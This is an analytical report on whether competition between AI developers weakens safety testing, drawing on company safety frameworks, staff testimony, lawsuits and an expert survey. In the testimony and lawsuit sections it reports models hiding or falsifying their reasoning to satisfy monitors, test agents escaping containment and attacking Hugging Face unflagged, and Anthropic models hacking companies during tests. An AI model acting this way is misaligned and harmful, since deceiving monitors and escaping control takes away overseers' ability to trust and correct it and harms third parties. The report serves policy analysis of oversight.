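Nobody knows the real values of a and l, and they may not favour delays. A company may hide a delay so that investors don't think its next model is in trouble. If it never announced a launch date, outsiders won't notice the delay. Amodei disclosed the six-week delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the disclosure could no longer attract buyers for the offering.

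Companies may also overstate the role of safety in some of the delays they announce, because safety is the most flattering explanation. A launch can slip because the model is weak, the chips are late or the safety tests went badly, and often for several of these reasons together.

A fairer count would start from all planned releases, not just those that made the news. An auditor with access to internal schedules could list every model a company intended to launch in a given year, then record whether each date moved, in which direction and why. The list would include uneventful launches, which press officers and whistleblowers have little reason to mention.

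## What companies and armed forces write into their own rules

Companies seldom explain exactly why they delayed a release or shortened a test. Their written rules can reveal more, because the drafters have to say in advance when the company would wait. The most direct evidence of what companies say they fear is the competitor clause in several developers' safety frameworks, which makes a developer's own requirements depend on what rivals do.

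But a change in a company's rules does not necessarily mean a change in its testing. A company can weaken a rule it has never had to apply and go on testing as before, or keep a strict rule and break it. Most competitor clauses also concern safeguards and pauses, not the length of tests. They matter here mainly because they can change what a company has to do after a bad result, and so how much test results affect its decision to release.

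### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for its existing safety measures.

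This promise made almost no exception for what competitors did. Anthropic could lower a model's level if the world's defences improved, but not because other companies had released equally dangerous models. It explained in a footnote that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes the one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. Losing customers would not have been enough to use this exception.

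### A wider exception in version 2

Anthropic widened the exception in the second version, which took effect in October 2024, so that it no longer applied only to malicious rivals. Anthropic might lower its own protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

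The same version changed how often Anthropic had to test. The policy had required a full assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model, and now required one after six, or sooner if the model's training had grown enough. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to test frequently instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. That is a sensible reason, unrelated to competition. But if competition pushes a company to improve its models faster, they will change more in six months.

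By May 2025, Anthropic had also written a target for testing time into its rules. Once a model was notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had fully tested, the company would "ideally" finish testing and decide what protections the model needed within about a month. The word "ideally" makes it hard to prove that Anthropic missed this target, and the target sets no minimum time for testing.

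The May 2025 rules were stricter about how Anthropic should respond to a bad result. If a model needed level 3 protections that weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need these stronger measures only rarely.

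That same month, Anthropic put its level 3 protections into use and stopped requiring them to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could manage such a theft, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. The timing is awkward because the company relaxed a standard just as it had to meet it, but the argument may still be correct. The changelog doesn't mention competition.

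### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic gives competition as the main reason. It said that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

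Anthropic divided its old commitments into two groups. It kept some that it would follow whatever its rivals did, including maintaining its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It moved more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

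Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared, having to choose between pausing and losing its place to a careless rival, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it thought that situation likely enough to prepare for. It kept the sentence containing this admission in version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current in early December.

This is unusually good evidence that fear of falling behind can give safety tests less power over a company's decisions, even if the tests themselves are no shorter or easier. Under the old policy, a test result could require Anthropic to stop until its protections were strong enough. Under the new one, the company may continue after publishing a report that acknowledges the risk is high and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead.

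Anthropic had other reasons for the change besides its rivals. Anthropic (2026) writes that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once the dangers became clear, but they had been slow to do so.

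Some of the protections might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". That would be true even if Anthropic had no rivals, but a company without rivals could wait until it was able to secure its model. Competition therefore explains why Anthropic no longer promises to wait.

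### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Version 3.4 has an appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", which lists the situations in which Anthropic would still hold back. The appendix's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause, and further acceleration looks likely.

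| Situation | What Anthropic would need to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that its risk is contained | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
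| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Most race models predict the greatest danger in that situation, and the argument about falling behind is strongest there. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in such a race, although it wrote in version 3.1 that it might still pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

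The other conditions may seldom hold. The leading American companies are so close together that Anthropic may never have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up. Strong evidence about every competitor is also hard to get, and a single secretive company could prevent the promise from ever taking effect. If there were five competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting good enough evidence about each, it would have that evidence about all five only 33% of the time.

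Anthropic's rules give other developers another reason to let outsiders inspect their safety work. A careful competitor makes Anthropic more likely to have to be careful too, but only if the competitor can prove it is careful.

Anthropic has also set rules for decisions that rely on comparisons with rivals. If it thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish an analysis comparing its models and protections with its competitors'. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, must both approve the report. In 2023 Anthropic had ruled out using other companies' dangerous models to justify weaker protections for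 its own.

### A partly favourable verdict

Williams and Freund, who wrote their assessment for GovAI, an AI policy research centre, disliked the change at first. They thought Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without a promise to pause. A company that breaks such a promise in public invites scrutiny from the press and perhaps from regulators, but a report that admits to high risk and defends the release anyway attracts much less attention. An actual pause would also have been a convincing warning to governments.

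They became more positive after studying the new policy, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the exception in version 2 already allowed it not to. The policy changed mainly in that Anthropic used to start with strict requirements it could relax if competitors were careless, and now starts with looser ones it will tighten if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

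The old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have required very expensive protections or even a pause. When test results are ambiguous, as Anthropic's often were, a strict rule can tempt a company to interpret them in its own favour. Dropping these requirements might make the company more honest about the results, but it also makes the results matter less.

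Williams and Freund conclude that it is better for a company to be open about its limits than to leave a promise in place that it won't honour. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, because these cover some models the company uses only internally. But Anthropic still mostly judges its own work. They suggest Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve every release above a certain level of capability. Neither would cost much, and both would protect safety work against competitive pressure more directly than a general statement of goals.

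Their main worry about the rest of the industry is that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the added openness. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first, so its example has influenced others before. If one company relaxes its rules because it fears careless rivals, and others relax theirs in response, the first company partly brings about what it feared.

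Some critics object to Anthropic's whole strategy, not just this policy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, some of them because they think it has pushed the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. Shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it was not a safe AI lab. On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters.

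### What Anthropic did after relaxing its rules

Public evidence up to the end of 2026, most of it from Anthropic, suggests that the new policy did not lead straight to weaker testing. In February the company set a goal of building an internal method for attacking its own safeguards that would find at least as many serious weaknesses as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal in October, almost three months early. The new method is automated, so it may also shorten future tests without weakening them.

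Anthropic has also made delays that its rules did not require. These include postponing the public release of its Mythos models and delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Nolan, it might extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Moving engineers during a race is probably better evidence of a company's priorities than the wording of its policies.

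Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened on the day it announced the training delay. A single day's price is weak evidence, especially as rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But it suggests that a company can announce a delay of this length without frightening its shareholders.

Amodei wants all developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, about a sixth to a quarter as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how far competition still limits what Anthropic will do alone, although some of it may simply be because the rule is an experiment.

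EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans a policy on how fast AI development should proceed, because rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

### Could one careful company's pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic's case for dropping its promise depends on the claim that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. A pause would do that only if it increased the danger from rivals by more than it reduced the danger from Anthropic's own models. Dangerous models that careless rivals would release whether or not Anthropic paused are therefore not, by themselves, a reason against pausing.

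The most likely way for this to happen is through lost influence. Suppose that a company's research and example reduce the total risk from its rivals by I percentage points, that a pause would cost it a share x of this influence, and that the pause would make its own next model safer by g points. For small risks, the pause does more harm than good when

xI > g

In an invented case, a three-month pause would cut the chance that a company's own model causes a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, so g is 1. The company also reduces the risk from each of its four rivals by 0.3 percentage points, so its influence, I, is 1.2. The pause would then backfire only if the company lost more than five-sixths of that influence during the three months. If it reduced each rival's risk by a full point, the threshold would fall to a quarter. If its influence were still 1.2 but it had no good use for the time, and the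 pause cut its own model's risk by only 0.1 points, the threshold would be a twelfth.

The argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than a short one. A company that is three months ahead can pause for six weeks and still lead. One that is level with its rivals would end up six weeks behind, but that would hardly stop it from doing safety research on powerful models. If a company paused indefinitely, its best researchers might leave, and its models would eventually be too weak to show what the newest ones can do.

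People disagree about how much a company's influence depends on being in front. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people have done this. This requires Anthropic to be an attractive employer, but not to have the best model. Amodei accepts that a company that isn't leading can still raise standards, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason not to race for first place, and also suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised.

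If the rivals are about as careful as the company that pauses, falling behind them does little harm. If they slow down in response, as they do in some race models, the pause makes them safer as well, and the calculation above understates its benefits. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, but each had just had security incidents, so neither was simply following the other.

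A pause also has to be useful. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, since researchers have plenty to study in current models. That makes g larger, which weakens the argument for continuing development without a pause. But Amodei still prefers coordinated limits, which would give developers the extra time without taking away their commercial advantage.

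Anthropic's argument is therefore plausible for a company that would have to stop for years while several reckless competitors caught up, but it is a weak reason not to test for another month. The old promise could have led to either kind of delay, and Anthropic dropped it without promising to make short pauses instead.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI added its own competitor clause when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first have to meet four conditions:

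- It would rigorously confirm that the other company's release had really changed the risks.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would establish that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This clause applies only if a rival releases something dangerous; the rival's launch date or market share would not be enough. OpenAI then has to do extra assessment before it can relax anything, so if it followed the clause faithfully, a careless competitor would in one respect cause it to do more safety work. OpenAI also promises a public statement, which gives outsiders a way to find out whether it has used the clause.

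The condition about overall risk is the most important and the easiest to abuse. Once a dangerous model is available to everyone, a second one may add little risk, because attackers could already get help from the first. OpenAI could then argue that weakening its safeguards would do no further harm. But two models can be more dangerous than one if they fail in different ways, or if the second is cheaper, more popular or slightly more capable. OpenAI would judge this itself, when it had a commercial reason to find that the extra risk was small.

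Having to stay more protective than the careless developer keeps OpenAI from having the weakest protections, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum. If most companies' protections rate 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and one company releases a dangerous model with protections at 40, a competitor with a clause like OpenAI's could drop to 41 and still be the more protective of the two. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, so it matters a great deal who decides whether that condition is met.

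### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind was even more open about its dependence on rivals. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its protections would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations had similar ones, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Google DeepMind thus reserved the right to wait for its rivals before putting protections in place, whereas OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a specific release.

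Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, depended on competitors less visibly. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's would no longer uniquely enable it, and could fall into a lower risk category without becoming any safer. Other companies' releases could therefore change Meta's assessment without a separate clause about competitors. Anthropic had rejected this comparison with rivals' models in 2023.

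xAI's framework of August 2025 relied more on numerical targets. One was that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous questions in a test. A number like that does not move when a rival releases something worse, and outsiders can check it if they have the test. But a company that wants to launch can choose an easy test or a generous number, so a fixed target is only as good as the measurement behind it.

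These documents show that leading developers commonly fear careless competitors, and that each allows for this in a different way. They don't show that any of the companies tested less as a result. All four had reasons to publish a framework that looked responsible but left them room to act, and a clause about rivals conveniently serves both purposes.

### When the country's security is at stake

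Companies sometimes make the same argument about rival nations. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly to keep authoritarian states from building the technology first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If they are right, fear of China is a reason to reject a permanent halt, but not to refuse several more weeks of testing.

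Armed forces, unlike companies, risk soldiers' lives both when a weapon arrives late and when it fails or attacks the wrong target. The US defence department tried to address both risks in its rules on autonomous weapons, which it reissued in January 2023 as Directive 3000.09. The rules required realistic tests, and many weapons also needed a review by senior officials before development began and another before troops received them. The reviewers had to check, among other things, that the testing was adequate. But the deputy secretary of defence could waive most of the review, but not the legal part, in cases of "urgent military need".

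That waiver resembles Anthropic's emergency exception of 2023 more than its policy of 2026. The strict rule applied by default, a named official had to decide to set it aside, and the reason had to be urgent. Such an exception leaves a record each time someone uses it, so investigators could later count how often officials set the rule aside for urgent reasons. Under Anthropic's current rules, the record would be in the Risk Reports, where the company must explain why it went ahead. Neither record would show how many tests staff never proposed because they expected somebody to call the matter urgent.

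## Testimony from experts, staff and lawsuits

No written record lists the tests that staff never proposed, but the staff may remember them. People who took part in a decision may also know whether anyone mentioned a competitor. Witnesses further away rely on what others told them. Nearly all witnesses also have something to gain from being believed, such as money, votes or a better reputation.

### A safety leader's resignation from OpenAI

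Jan Leike, who jointly led an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI more capable than people, resigned in May 2024, days after the launch of GPT-4o. He wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it.

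A shortage of computing power is one of the signs of a lower priority. But Leike's team needed the computing power for research, and in the post he did not describe a shortened test or blame a competitor. A company with no rivals might also neglect long-term research in favour of products that earn money.

Leike joined Anthropic later that month. Anthropic benefits when people think OpenAI is careless, which is a reason for some caution about his criticism. But if he sincerely thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, he would also have had a good reason to move to Anthropic.

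### Ethics staff and product launches

An older interview study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), describes similar frustrations at technology companies more generally. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These employees struggled to make ethics a priority when their colleagues were working towards the next launch. Their companies rewarded staff for improving metrics, but ethical problems are hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues whose knowledge they needed, and anyone who raised a problem took a personal risk.

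The ethics staff in the study saw launches push their own work aside, so their evidence is unusually direct. But the study is out of date, because it appeared a few months before Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It also concerns ethics in general, not tests for catastrophic dangers. Today's testers can show executives test scores, which the ethics staff often could not, and evidence that a model outscores human experts on virology questions is harder to dismiss than a general worry about harm.

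The interviews also suggest how safety work can lose priority even at a company with no competitors. A manager judged on whether a product ships on time has a reason to resent a late review. Competition may make deadlines tighter, but the interviews can't show by how much, because all the companies covered have rivals.

### Two accounts of the dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' explanations. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

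The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. The messages and the policy would show how serious the breach was, and whether OpenAI usually dismisses people for similar ones. Neither side is neutral, since the researchers have careers to protect and California was already investigating OpenAI, which gave the company a strong reason to deny that it punishes safety staff.

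The dispute could affect how much evaluators learn from their tests, although it is not about a shortened test. METR's examination of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, relied partly on an interview with an Anthropic employee. If a developer's employees withhold information from evaluators because they fear for their jobs, extra days of testing may not make up for it.

The three researchers also said in a letter that they feared communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If the researchers are right, silence from OpenAI's remaining staff is poor evidence that those staff are satisfied.

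### What employees told Axios

About six weeks after the dismissals, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on the debates inside both companies, using more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

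Researchers and other employees who knew what releasing these models would mean told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several also felt executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

The sources feared a decision that executives had not yet made. When the article appeared, both companies were holding back models far more powerful than the ones they sold, which looks more like waiting than rushing. The sources may know of earlier decisions that make them distrust their leaders, but the article does not describe executives overruling a test result to beat a rival.

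They also describe problems besides haste. Researchers have not found a way to control the most advanced models. According to the sources, some of these models hide their reasoning completely or write a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick their testers, a problem that longer tests would not solve.

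Two dozen is a large number of sources for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and some of the sources were not employees. As with the earlier leaks about OpenAI, the number of sources doesn't show how common the worry is.

The employees' account is somewhat more believable because staff at AI companies often own shares, which could lose value if a release were cancelled. But claims that models are too powerful to sell can impress investors, so people who make such claims aren't necessarily arguing against their own interests.

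OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to the pretraining delay it had announced. Both replies are the companies' own promises or descriptions of their conduct.

### Models that companies use before releasing them

Some people at the two companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would remove the pressure to finish testing in time for a public launch, but not the pressure to start using the model to build the next one. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

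Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said in September that models used inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan thought published evaluations might not represent how companies had used their models. Chan suggested that too little red teaming might have contributed to some recent incidents, but did not name any.

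Chan does not work at a developer and partly inferred this from publicly known incidents. But Chan is well connected to the industry, having just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders. Companies have also confirmed part of this account.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the July 2026 test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' actions. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests, and Anthropic said the models had been running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions.

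These admissions are strong evidence because they embarrass the companies that made them, though OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. They do not by themselves show that the companies rushed, since testers often switch safeguards off on purpose to see everything a model can do. When safeguards are off, the company depends much more on isolating the model and watching it closely.

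The Hugging Face incident also suggests that more testing is not always safer. The danger came from the test itself, so running it for longer in the same environment would have given the agents more time to escape. If competition led OpenAI to neglect anything here, it was the safety of the test.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI has not had to answer this allegation at trial.

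California infers this culture mainly from OpenAI's actions. It alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. California also accuses the company of breaking its own policies after assuring the public that it kept its tests under strict control.

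In the complaint, the California Attorney General says OpenAI recently admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each incident was. Anthropic found only three escapes when it reviewed its cybersecurity tests, but the two companies may have counted different things.

If true, these allegations show poor monitoring and containment, but not that OpenAI shortened a test or feared a particular competitor. California alleges that OpenAI "aggressively moved forward with testing and experiments" despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient, which is in one respect the opposite of testing too little. Fear of falling behind could have made the company unwilling to stop and fix the test environment, but so could overconfidence.

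California has also seen few internal documents. It makes its allegations on "information and belief", a legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling.

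OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the California attorney general's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said the company takes such misbehaviour seriously and has cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office.

OpenAI is right that it isn't the only company with this problem, since Anthropic's models escaped too. This is consistent with the argument about competition. Every developer might have the problem because it is technically difficult, or because they are all competing and none wants to stop to solve it.

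"OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety," California Attorney General Bonta wrote in a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bonta too has something to gain, because California elects its attorney general and a lawsuit against a famous company attracts attention. The state is also seeking money from OpenAI and a court order to stop the risky activities.

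Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. The press release *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings while it marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children. If Florida proves this, it will be a clear case of safety concerns having no effect on a release. Uthmeier is a Republican and Bonta a Democrat, so loyalty to one party is unlikely to explain both lawsuits.

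### What a trial could reveal

A lawsuit can produce much better evidence than the complaint that starts it, because a court can order a company to hand over its schedules and messages, and lawyers can question its executives under oath. This way, California might obtain internal records that show whether a rival's plans changed OpenAI's tests.

But many cases end without a judgement on the facts. Elon Musk accused OpenAI of deceiving him by taking his money and abandoning its nonprofit mission. In 2026 a jury rejected the lawsuit because he had waited too long to file it, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). The verdict therefore does not establish whether OpenAI kept its promises.

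### The same allegation in several lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents alleged in their lawsuit that competition shortened the tests of GPT-4o, and other lawsuits have since made the same allegation. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), about a ChatGPT user whose mental state deteriorated, also alleges that Altman overruled the safety team and "compressed months of safety testing into a single week" because of competition.

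The Lines complaint gets the order of events wrong. It quotes Leike's warning about "shiny products" and Altman's promise to do more, then alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market instead of following through. But Leike published that warning four days after the launch, so although the rushed tests may support his criticism, they cannot show that OpenAI ignored it.

Repetition can make an allegation seem better supported than it is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much a statement should count:

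odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the statement if it is true) / (chance of the statement if it is false)

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company shortened a safety test because of a rival. Plaintiffs would probably allege this if it were true, but they might also allege it if it were false, because it helps their case. If they would make the allegation 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false (both numbers are invented), the allegation multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the investigator's estimate to 60%.

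Two more lawsuits that copy the allegation from the same source should not change the estimate. An investigator who mistook them for independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and reach an estimate of 77%.

An admission from the company would be far more convincing, because the company would almost never admit to shortening a test if it hadn't. If the chance of an admission is only 20% when the company has shortened a test and 1% when it hasn't, a single admission raises the estimated probability that the test was shortened from 50% to 95%.

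### The nonprofits' lawsuit against five developers

Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, filed their own lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They asked a California court to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). None of the companies had filed a response by the next day, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

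In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups allege that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent further harm and no reliable way to control their systems. In support, they mostly quote the companies' own leaders, such as Dario Amodei, who estimated about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite the warning about insurance in Anthropic's prospectus.

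These quotations are good evidence that executives know about the danger, but much weaker evidence about testing, because an executive who fears a catastrophe might test a great deal or hardly at all. One of Altman's remarks also dates from 2015, when OpenAI had no products to test. And companies list alarming risks in a prospectus partly because investors can sue them for leaving one out.

Competition may explain why the companies keep developing AI despite the warnings, since firms in some race models keep racing even though they would prefer that nobody did. But executives may also believe that the benefits of AI outweigh the risk. The plaintiffs have a reason to present the warnings in the worst light, because groups that campaign for limits on AI can gain publicity from a lawsuit even if they lose it.

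### A survey of 272 experts

The broadest testimony comes from experts, most of whom have not seen these decisions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can change their answers after reading what others wrote. The experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. They answered anonymously in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 completed all three.

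The researchers gave the experts definitions of 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts did this first for a future in which companies and governments carry on as they are, and again for one in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

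"Competitive dynamics", the category for developers or states that race each other, tied for the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, carrying on as now | Chance with practical safety measures | Share of experts who chose it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
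| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Not in the top five |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

The last column comes from a separate question, in which all the experts could pick three of the 24 risks. Competitive dynamics ranks lower there, possibly because only people who claimed expertise in a risk had rated its severity, and specialists may worry more about their own subject. The exact order in the rest of the table means little, because the uncertainty range around the 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) overlaps with the ranges for the other three risks.

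The study's definition of competitive dynamics includes the claim that competition weakens safety assessment, so the study doesn't test that claim. The experts read that racing increases the risk that developers "release unsafe and error-prone systems", and then rated how much harm would follow. An expert who doubted this could give a low rating, but no separate question covered the effect. A high rating might also reflect fear of an arms race between states rather than of hurried product launches.

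Agreement among the 272 experts is weaker evidence than 272 independent observations would be, because many of the experts have presumably read the same models, news reports and books about AI races. In the second and third rounds they also saw one another's ratings and reasons, which can correct misunderstandings but makes their final answers less independent. An engineer who watched a manager cancel a test would have first-hand knowledge of something that most of the panel could only guess.

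The panel may also be more worried than experts in general. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to specialise in its risks and to answer a long questionnaire about them. The researchers note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good record. Because the experts were anonymous, they had little to gain personally from any one answer, but many work in a field that receives more money and attention when people take these risks seriously.

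The experts thought practical measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about ten percentage points, one of the largest falls for any risk. They may consider racing unusually easy to restrain, but the size of the fall may also be partly due to the fact that a risk that starts high has further to fall. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart. They also deliberately left the measures vague, so one expert may have imagined a treaty between rival states and another a few extra weeks of testing.
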